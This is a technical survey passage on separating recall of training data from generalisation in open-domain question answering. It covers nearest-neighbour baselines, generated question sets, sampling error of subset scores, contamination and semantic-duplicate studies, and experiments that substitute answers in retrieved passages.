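The two nearest-neighbour systems in the table each find the training question most similar to the test question and return its answer. One uses TF-IDF to measure similarity by shared words and needs no training. The other, the dense system, compares embeddings from DPR's question encoder. Neither can return an answer that is missing from the training set, so both score 0.0 on novel answers.

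The dense system nevertheless scores 26.7 in total on Open Natural Questions, against BART's 26.5. It also beats BART on TriviaQA (28.9 to 26.7) but is slightly behind on WebQuestions (26.4 to 27.4). On seen questions, it matches the complete DPR system on Open Natural Questions and beats it on TriviaQA (81.5 to 80.4) and WebQuestions (78.8 to 74.1). A total of about 27% on Open Natural Questions therefore doesn't show that a system can do more than recognise a stored question.

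Copying occasionally works for new questions too. A system asked for the highest mountain in Nepal could find a training question about the highest mountain in Asia and correctly return "Mount Everest". The dense system gets 7.0% of the new questions with seen answers right, and BART does only a little better at 10.2%.

The method can do well even when answers are a paragraph long. On ELI5, a dataset of Reddit questions, Krishna and colleagues retrieved the most similar training questions and returned the longest of their answers. This outperformed two trained systems that retrieve passages and generate an answer from them.

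Nearest-neighbour systems also have a practical advantage, because question-answer pairs take up little space. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest for systems with limited storage, which used new questions collected in the same way as Natural Questions. A team from University College London and Facebook entered a system that stored the original training pairs and 2.3 million generated ones. It won the track for systems under 500 MiB, with 33.4% exact match. A 29 MB version won the track for the smallest system to reach 25%.

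Human raters then reversed the 500 MiB result. They judged 39.4% of the copying system's answers definitely correct, compared with 42.2% for a rival system from NAVER, which extracts answers from passages. Relative to exact match, the rival's score rose by 32% and the copying system's by 18%. This fits the suspicion that exact match favours stored answers, which already have the expected wording. But the 29 MB copying system gained 21%, about as much as most of the larger passage-based systems, so the competition results are inconclusive on this point.

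### Adding 65 million generated questions

If a closed-book system mostly repeats training pairs, one way to improve it is to supply many more of them. Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia in four steps:

1. A model ranks 21 million passages by how likely people are to ask about them, and the best 10 million go forward.
2. Other models pick out names, dates and phrases that could serve as answers.
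3. A version of BART writes questions for each answer.
4. FiD tries to answer each question without being told which passage it came from. The pair stays in the collection only if FiD's answer matches the original one.

The last step removed questions that make sense only alongside their source passage, discarding more than three quarters of the 279 million. The remaining collection, called PAQ for "probably asked questions", contains about 90% of the answers in the development set of Open Natural Questions.

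Lewis, Wu and colleagues trained BART on PAQ and the original training pairs together, then continued training it on the original pairs alone. They also built RePAQ, a nearest-neighbour system that searches both collections for the most similar question and returns its answer. A second model can rerank the best 50 candidates.

| System on Open Natural Questions | Total | Seen question | Seen answer | Novel answer |
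| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART, original pairs | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART, original pairs and PAQ | 28.2 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| The same, then original pairs alone | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |
| RePAQ without reranking | 41.7 | 65.4 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| RePAQ with reranking | 47.3 | 73.5 | 39.7 | 26.0 |

Adding PAQ to the training data raised BART's total score by only 1.7 points. But its score on seen answers more than doubled, and its score on novel answers rose from almost nothing to 9.4. After weighting, these two gains add about 7.5 points to the total, and the fall on seen questions removes nearly 5 of them. The original pairs made up only about one in 800 of the combined training set, so it isn't surprising that BART memorised them less well.

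The final round of training raised the total by another 4.5 points. All of this came from seen questions, whose score rose by 17 points while the other two scores fell slightly. The fall on novel answers, from 9.4 to 7.5, is about seven questions out of 364 and could be chance. Someone choosing by total would pick the later version, which recalls the original training set better but shows no sign of improvement on new questions.

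RePAQ copies every answer, as the earlier nearest-neighbour systems do, but it still gets 26.0% of the novel answers right. With reranking, it beats RAG on all three subsets. This is because the subsets still use the original training set as their reference set, while RePAQ can also copy from the 65 million question-answer pairs in PAQ. When RePAQ answers correctly, the question it retrieved is a paraphrase of the test question in 89% of cases, so most of its correct answers are to questions that would count as seen if the reference set included PAQ. A good score on novel answers is evidence of generalisation only if the reference set includes everything the system can copy.

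### Are novel answers simply harder?

The subsets differ in how rare their answers are, as well as in what the system saw during training. Novel answers tend to be rarer, so a system could score lower on them even if it had memorised nothing.

One way to test this is to use a system that never learned from the training questions. To such a system, a test question with a paraphrase in the training set is as new as any other, so a difference between subsets must have some other cause. Ram, Shachaf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision*, provide such a comparison for the retrieval stage of open-book systems. They tested three retrievers:

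- BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. It needs no training.
- Spider learns from Wikipedia alone. Its training procedure finds a phrase that recurs in two passages of an article, cuts a short stretch of text around the phrase out of one passage to serve as a question, and trains the model to find the other passage.
- DPR learns from the questions in each dataset's training set.

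The measure is the percentage of questions for which an accepted answer occurs in the top 20 passages. Each cell shows the score on the whole test set, then the score on novel answers alone.

| Dataset | BM25 | Spider | DPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Natural Questions | 62.9 → 55.5 | 68.3 → 60.7 | 80.1 → 68.7 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 → 56.0 | 75.8 → 55.6 | 79.7 → 56.4 |
| WebQuestions | 62.4 → 53.6 | 65.9 → 54.8 | 74.3 → 60.0 |

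On Open Natural Questions, BM25 and Spider each score about 7.5 points lower on questions with novel answers than on the whole test set, although they have no training questions to memorise. DPR scores 11.4 points lower. If the questions are equally hard for all three, difficulty accounts for about two thirds of DPR's fall, and for 20 of its 23 points on TriviaQA. The objection that these questions are harder is therefore largely right about retrieval, and exposure to the training set accounts for only another three to five points. These figures understate the falls because the whole test set includes the questions with novel answers. If those questions are compared with the remaining ones instead, the falls on Open Natural Questions are about 12 points each for BM25 and Spider and 18 for DPR.

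The measure may cause some of the fall for BM25 and Spider. A common answer such as "United States" can appear by chance in one of 20 irrelevant passages, while an obscure name rarely does. An accepted answer with unusual wording, such as "1,020 – 1,080 kg", may not appear in any relevant passage. Both effects make novel answers look harder to find than they are.

Mao and colleagues report retrieval scores for all three subsets of Open Natural Questions, using the top 100 passages. BM25 finds an answer for 81.2% of seen questions, 85.1% of seen answers and 70.6% of novel answers. DPR's figures are 93.2%, 89.5% and 76.8%. For BM25, seen questions are no easier than new questions with seen answers. Mao and colleagues attribute its relatively poor result on seen questions to its inability to match different wordings. But BM25 searches for passages in every subset, so it has the same weakness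 in all three. DPR's training on paraphrases of the seen questions explains the gap between the two systems on those questions at least as well.

BM25's score falls by 14.5 points from seen to novel answers and DPR's falls by 12.7, so having trained on an answer gives DPR no apparent advantage in finding it again. The complete DPR system's exact-match score falls by 15.3 points over the same step, and much of that may be due to harder questions. It falls by 35 points from seen questions to seen answers, but BM25's results give no reason to attribute that drop to difficulty.

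Retrieval scores cannot show how hard a question is for a closed-book system, but comparing two systems on the same subset at least holds the questions constant. FiD answers about a third of the novel-answer questions, so they are answerable, and something other than their difficulty must explain BART's 0.8%.

Researchers could also estimate the difficulty of each question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, demonstrates a statistical model that does this using the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Here, the statistical model would need results from systems that had not trained on the reference set, because a question that every system had memorised would look easy.

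### The sampling error of a subset score

The uncertainty of about five points in a subset score follows from the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. For answers marked simply right or wrong, the standard error is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the proportion of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals calculated this way include the true value in 95% of repeated samples. FiD's score of 71.3% on about 325 seen questions has a standard error of 2.5 points, so its interval is 71.3 ± 4.9.

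The table applies this to three systems on Open Natural Questions, on the assumption that all the subset scores come from the annotated sample of 1,000. BART's score on novel answers needs a different method.

| System | Seen question (about 325) | Seen answer (about 311) | Novel answer (about 364) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiD | 71.3 ± 4.9 | 48.3 ± 5.6 | 34.5 ± 4.9 |
| T5-11B | 77.2 ± 4.6 | 22.2 ± 4.6 | 9.4 ± 3.0 |
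| BART | 67.6 ± 5.1 | 10.2 ± 3.4 | 0.8 (0.3 to 2.4) |

BART's 0.8% would be three correct answers out of 364. For this score, the usual formula gives an interval that extends below zero, and for a system with no correct answers it gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise it for this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds only for large samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have included the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval (1927), which stays between 0 and 100%. The table uses the Wilson interval for BART's score. For a system with no correct answers out of 364, it would run from 0 to 1.0%.

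The difference between two systems' scores has its own standard error. If we treat the scores of T5-11B and FiD on seen questions as independent, T5-11B's lead is 5.9 ± 6.7 points, so FiD could actually be slightly better. FiD's lead on novel answers is 25.1 ± 5.7 points, so it is almost certainly better there. T5-11B's lead is therefore less certain than FiD's, and its extra training on the development questions may have contributed to it.

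But the two systems answered the same questions, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. This removes much of the luck of drawing an easy or hard sample, because systems tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, T5-11B's lead would be 5.9 ± 4.8, which just excludes zero. Calculating the actual correlation requires the individual answers, which a table of averages doesn't contain.

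Miller also warns that the simple formula understates the error when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, correcting for this tripled the standard error. Paraphrases could also form such groups, but they should be rare here. Each seen question has an average of 2.8 paraphrases among the 79,168 training questions, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain only about 0.04 of them.

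Researchers can identify questions with novel answers without annotation, so they can use all of them. Ram and colleagues count 1,313 in Open Natural Questions, 3,201 in TriviaQA and 856 in WebQuestions. With 1,313 questions, a score of 34.5% is uncertain by 2.6 points either way instead of 4.9. To enlarge the subset of seen questions, people must annotate more of the test set. Reducing the uncertainty of that subset's score to two points could take about 2,000 seen questions, but the whole test set of Open Natural Questions probably contains only about 1,200.

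A useful report would give each subset's score, number of questions and interval, and name the reference set used to sort the questions. With the shares of the three subsets, a reader could recalculate the total for a different mix of questions. Scores for a nearest-neighbour system and an untrained retriever would show how well a system can do by copying alone and how much harder one subset is than another. The report should also specify whether the intervals refer to accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions or on the wider population of similar questions. NIST distinguishes these two measures, and two systems can differ clearly on the first without differing clearly on the second.

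Few researchers provide even the intervals. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles about language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Overlap figures are also uncommon. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that the developers of only 9 of 30 models had published overlap statistics or the training data needed to calculate them. The statistical calculations take little effort. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library that computes intervals and significance tests from a table of per-question results. If developers published such tables, other researchers could sort the questions against a new reference set and rescore the systems without running them again.

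## Recalling seen questions, and what counts as the same question

To answer a seen question from memory, a system has to store the training pair, recognise that the test question asks the same thing, and return the stored answer. Even the best of the early systems often couldn't do this. T5-11B got nearly a quarter of the seen questions in Open Natural Questions wrong, and its score doesn't show which step failed.

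In these datasets, recognising a repeated question is usually easy. Lewis and colleagues examined 100 repeated pairs and found that 81 differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 required more sophisticated understanding of language. In one of the harder pairs, the first question asks on which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived. The second asks on which English island Aidan, an Irish-born missionary, founded a monastery, and adds that a 1970s folk-rock band has the same name. The answer to both is Lindisfarne, but the questions share little wording apart from Aidan's name.

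With a sample of 100, the true share of pairs this hard could be from about 2% to 11%. Even at 11%, a score on seen questions mostly measures whether a system can spot a near-copy.

### When a similar wording has a different answer

A system that accepts looser matches will recall more seen questions, but it will also give stored answers to questions that only look familiar. The training set of Open Natural Questions includes "who won the first individual olympic medal for india", and the test set includes a question about who won India's first Olympic medal. The answer to both is Norman Pritchard. If the test question had been about the first individual *gold* medal, the answer would have been Abhinav Bindra, who won it in 2008. A nearest-neighbour system would probably still return Pritchard, because the wording is so close.

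In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models for this kind of error. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the days add up. The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. The altered riddles are not harder in themselves, since 100 people who each tried a few riddles got 80.5% of the altered ones right and 50.5% of the originals.

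Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models' errors came from recalling particular riddles or from treating anything that sounds like a riddle as a trick question. They gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general tendency to treat riddles as trick questions would not explain why the errors depend on the individual riddle. However, all nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the problem may be smaller when a model works through a question first.

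Models make similar errors on well-known logic puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles and found that leading models sometimes reproduced a memorised solution that no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that every model tested did much better on 97 known puzzles than on versions with the difficulty removed.

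In these studies, the researchers could only infer what the models had been trained on. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) controlled this by pretraining new models on text with test items inserted, choosing at random which items to insert and how often. Some items came from WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that are nearly identical but have different answers. Typically, one sentence might ask what was too large if a trophy did not fit into a suitcase, and the other what was too small. Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence of a pair. The models then did worse on the other sentence than on sentences whose partner had not been inserted. Because the items were chosen at random, the likely cause is that the models had memorised the inserted sentence.

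### How many copies a model needs

Researchers can also measure how often a model must see a test item before it can recall the answer, by inserting items into its training data in controlled amounts. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and varied the number of copies of the test set in each model's training data from 0 to 3,162.

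With up to 10 copies, the models solved barely more problems than with none. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply to its maximum. One hundred copies is a very large share of the training text, about 2% for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest.

The models had stored the solutions but could not solve the problems in any other form. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems and kept the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04%, the same as when the training data contained no copies of the problems. Changing the numbers and keeping the wording had the same effect. This is strong evidence of verbatim recall, but only for small models that could not otherwise do competition mathematics. A larger model might match a reworded problem to the stored solution, or adapt the solution to new numbers.

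A single copy does leave a trace, even if it doesn't help a model solve anything. Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the words of the correct solutions. They then fitted a curve to show how loss falls with the amount of computation used in training:

loss = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the amount of computation, *C*₀ and *α* describe how quickly the loss falls, and *E* is the floor it would approach with unlimited computation. The estimated floor was 3.594 for models trained without any copies of the test set. Almost all the models trained with one copy had a loss below that. By this estimate, no amount of clean training could have lowered the loss as much as one copy did, although a floor extrapolated from five small models is uncertain.

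Wei and colleagues found an effect on accuracy with far fewer copies. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters and inserted each item between 0 and 256 times. When the rest of the corpus had 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks and on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. These tests require much less recall than MATH. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by giving the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas a MATH solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and one error can make it wrong.

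What a model remembers depends on the amount of other training text and the timing of the copies, as well as their number. The same number of copies had a weaker effect with 500 billion tokens of other text than with 100 billion. When Wei and colleagues inserted the items only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than it did with copies spread throughout. A question can therefore count as seen because it is in the reference set, even though the model has forgotten it.

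Memorising the inserted questions helped the models little with other questions. On questions that Wei and colleagues had not inserted, the models' scores rose slightly for PopQA and for some versions of one multiple-choice test, but fell for WinoGrande. Another of their models was pretrained on text that included paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but it still failed to answer the original questions.

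Fine-tuning also repeats items, because training usually goes through the data several times. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, compared the same model after 3 and 10 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Its usual scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were almost identical at 75.6% and 76.4%, but other tests showed small declines after 10 passes. When a harmless opening sentence preceded the answer, the model averaged 72.4%, down from 74.1%. It also averaged 2.1 points less on six other benchmarks, though about half of that gap came from one of them.

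### Semantic duplicates

Lewis and colleagues' annotators sometimes accepted question pairs that were not strict paraphrases, as with the two questions about bin Laden. They matched a test question about the book Charles Darwin wrote in 1859 to a training question that gives no year. They also matched a question about the Mets' last World Series win to one about when the team won the pennant, the league title decided before the World Series. In each case, a model that has learned the training question and its answer can answer the test question.

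In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) define a semantic duplicate as a training item that differs from a test item on the surface but has the same underlying logic or algorithm, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The relation can be one-way. A training task that is more general than the test task counts as a duplicate, but one that covers only part of the test task does not.

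For example, one test item asks for a program that finds the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If we replace each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, the first task becomes a case of the second. Few people would call these the same question, and comparing their wording would not reveal the connection.

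Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They covered a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages. The search had two stages:

1. A program computed an embedding for every benchmark item and every piece of training text. For each benchmark item, it kept the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings. From these, it took either the 100 closest or a random 100 in each of five datasets.
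2. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate. A stronger version of Gemini then checked the pairs that the first had accepted.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, and for 75.9% of the items in CodeForces, which contains harder problems from programming competitions. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems are stated differently and share only the algorithm.

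Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. But checking hundreds of candidates per item also makes false matches more likely. In their validation, the first judge wrongly accepted about 5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, it would wrongly accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates 99% of the time, so the result depends heavily on the second check. The MBPP finding still looks sound, since the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of the items. For CodeForces, this was true of only 28%, and the rest of the 76% were matched only to lower-ranked candidates.

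Developers normally remove test items from training data by searching for shared strings of words or characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. The most effective, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, matches strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, while all the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, so the easiest pairs to catch may have been removed before the search for duplicates began. But string matching cannot catch two differently worded problems that are solved by the same algorithm.

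### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks into a "seen" half and an "unseen" half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of only the seen half, with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark, a different test of a related skill. They call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to the unseen half but not to related benchmarks.

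MuSR consists of murder mysteries that a program builds from a tree of facts about two suspects. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid using clues. The controls were TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (other Python tasks) for MBPP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before → after |
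| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same facts, new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| MuSR | Facts about the innocent suspect changed | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, with clues reordered and categories replaced | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 → 50.4 |
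| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, every kind of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. Recalling particular stories would have helped only with the seen half, so the model had evidently learned something about solving these mysteries in general.

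The results on ZebraLogic were different. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on both halves of the test, more so on the seen half, but semantic duplicates made little difference, and the most heavily altered ones reduced accuracy by almost nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that these altered puzzles and their solutions were too unlike those in the test. The comparison between the halves is also flawed because Olmo 3's original training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items, so many "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model.

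On MBPP, exact copies raised scores by nearly 17 points on the seen half and about 2 on the unseen half, which looks like plain memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped the two halves about equally, by 9 and 7 points, but these gains are uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The largest gain, almost 12 points, was on HumanEval, the control. Because the benefit extended to another benchmark, it is not shallow generalisation by Spiesberger and colleagues' own definition.

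They also fine-tuned the model on training texts that had embeddings close to those of the benchmark items but were not duplicates. Scores on MuSR and MBPP barely changed, and the score on ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%, so general similarity of subject does not explain the gains.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to match the natural rate of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the texts they sampled from the closest 0.1% were semantic duplicates, which implies that roughly 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 items in the seen half. They then trained three models, one on this mixture, one on the original examples alone ("clean"), and one on a version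 with exact copies. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Unseen half: clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies | Seen half: clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |

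Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. With exact copies, the Qwen models memorised nearly all of the seen half, but their accuracy on the unseen half was about the same as with semantic duplicates.

The result for Olmo 3 is the least secure. Halfway through training, the clean and contaminated versions scored about the same on the unseen half. A gap appeared later, partly because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contamination rate is also "natural" only for MBPP, whose simple tasks have many equivalents in published code. The search found no duplicates for MuSR.

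In these experiments, whether a question counts as seen depends on what counts as a duplicate. Every MBPP item has a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, so none is unseen if such duplicates count. Counting only paraphrases would class many items as unseen even though the training data contain everything needed to solve them. Comparing scores on seen and unseen questions can also fail to reveal the effect of training. Scores on both halves of MuSR rose by about 20 points, but they ended up nearly equal, which would normally suggest that overlap had not affected the result.

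It is less clear that duplication caused the gain on the unseen half, whose items had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Only the contaminated models practised on murder mysteries in the benchmark's format, and that practice alone might have caused the gain. The main comparisons do not include a model trained on newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item. If such a model improved as much, practice would explain the gain.

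The controls are also too weak to show that the gains were shallow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement in reasoning. The contaminated Qwen3 model did improve slightly on it. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so even a real improvement at logic puzzles might not affect scores on it. Semantic duplicates produced a large gain only on HumanEval, the control most like its target benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that flat control scores are only weak evidence, and recommend a control that is from the same domain as the target benchmark and on which the model already scores well above chance.

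## Choosing among answers seen in training

Lewis and colleagues point out that a classifier over the training answers could get every question in the seen-answer subset right. The classifier scores every answer on a fixed list and returns the one with the highest score.

Choosing from the list is still much harder than recall, because the system has to link a known answer to a new question. TriviaQA has more than 40,000 distinct answers, so a random choice would almost never be right. The systems that Lewis and colleagues tested, including the nearest-neighbour ones, scored an average of 45 points lower on new questions with seen answers than on seen questions.

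### Shortcuts to a familiar answer

A system can often shorten the list of possible answers without knowing the relevant fact. The wording of a question usually indicates the type of answer, since "who" calls for a person and "when" for a date. Within a type, some answers are much more common than others. Suppose 500 training questions have a country as their answer, and 100 of those answers are the United States. A system that answered "United States" whenever a question asked for a country would get about 20% of similar test questions right.

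Another shortcut is to choose an answer that often appeared near words in the question during training. If a painter's name mostly appears near "France" in the training text, a system may answer "France" when asked where the painter died, even if the painter died elsewhere. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error in systems that read a sentence and identify how the people and places in it are related. Such a system may label Switzerland as someone's country of residence because the two often went together in training, even if the sentence does not mention where anyone lives.

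Favouring frequent training answers can't help with novel answers, so part of a system's better score on seen answers may come from lucky guesses.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

One way to find out whether an open-book system takes its answer from the passage or from its training is to make the two disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, did this with T5 models that they had fine-tuned on Natural Questions, with one retrieved passage per question. The test has four steps:

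1. Take a question whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, along with a passage that contains the answer. One question asks who the US fought in World War 1, and the passage states that it declared war on Germany.
2. Keep the question only if the model answers it correctly with this passage.
3. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. The US now declares war on Taiwan.
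4. Ask the question again with the altered passage, and record whether the model gives the old answer, the new one or something else.

A model that relies on the passage should now answer "Taiwan". If it answers "Germany", it must have got this from its parameters. Longpre and colleagues summarise the results as a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = old answers ÷ (old answers + new answers)

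For example, the model in the original experiment gave the old answer to 17% of the questions and the new one to 47%, according to figures quoted in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022). Its ratio is 17 ÷ (17 + 47), or about 27%. The ratio ignores the remaining 36% of questions, for which the model gave neither answer. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such responses, nearly half were made up and matched nothing in the passage. One passage had been altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

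The ratio depended heavily on whether the original answer appeared in the fine-tuning set. The last column shows the ratio after Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, with the new answers marked as correct.

| Questions | Memorisation ratio | After training on altered passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training questions | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| Development questions, answer in training set | 27.1% | 1.9% |
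| Development questions, answer not in training set | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The second row combines seen questions with new questions that have seen answers, so recalling whole questions may explain some of the 27.1%, but probably not all of it. In the test set of Open Natural Questions, about half of the questions whose answers occur in training are seen questions. If the same was true here, seen questions would need a ratio of about 50% to produce the 27.1% on their own, but even the training questions had a ratio of only 29.5%. Learning an answer to one question apparently makes a model more likely to give it for another, even when the passage contradicts it.

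This habit also seems to have lowered the model's scores on novel answers. After the extra training, its exact-match score on questions with novel answers and unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, while its score on questions with answers from the training set rose by only 1.5 points.

Larger models relied on memory more. On training questions and development questions with answers from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version. For the largest models, the ratio also rose on questions with novel answers, which suggests that they were using facts from pretraining.

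Longpre and colleagues also varied the replacement answer, which revealed some of the model's shortcuts. The model was more likely to accept a famous person's name than an obscure person's, but fame mattered less when the original answer was not in the training set. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model gave the old answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. It had evidently learned what type of answer to expect. Giving the old answer is reasonable here, because the passage no longer makes sense. Even ordinary replacements sometimes damaged the text. Human judges found 84% of those passages grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals.

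### Several passages and newer models

Chen and colleagues objected that reading a single passage is unrealistic. DPR's top passage contains the answer to only about half of the questions in Open Natural Questions. A model trained on these passages must often give an answer that isn't in the passage, which it can only do from memory. Longpre and colleagues had already found that training on worse passages led to a higher memorisation ratio.

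Chen and colleagues therefore trained versions of FiD on different numbers of passages, then replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The table shows their results on Open Natural Questions.

| Passages in training / in test | Answer among retrieved passages | Old answer | New answer | Memorisation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 / 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% |
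| 100 / 1 | 88.7% | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| 100 / 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |

On TriviaQA, the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100. The third row shows that the passages used in training matter most, since a model trained with 100 passages rarely answered from memory even when it received only one in the test. But a low ratio does not mean that the model read correctly. With 100 passages, it still gave neither answer to a third of the questions. Chen and colleagues also found that when the passages disagreed, the model tended to give the answer that matched its memory.

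The commercial models of early 2026 usually accept a false statement in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Missing knowledge probably isn't the main reason, although the models got only 46% to 62% of the questions right without the false sentence. In a version that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence equally often whether that answer had been right or wrong.

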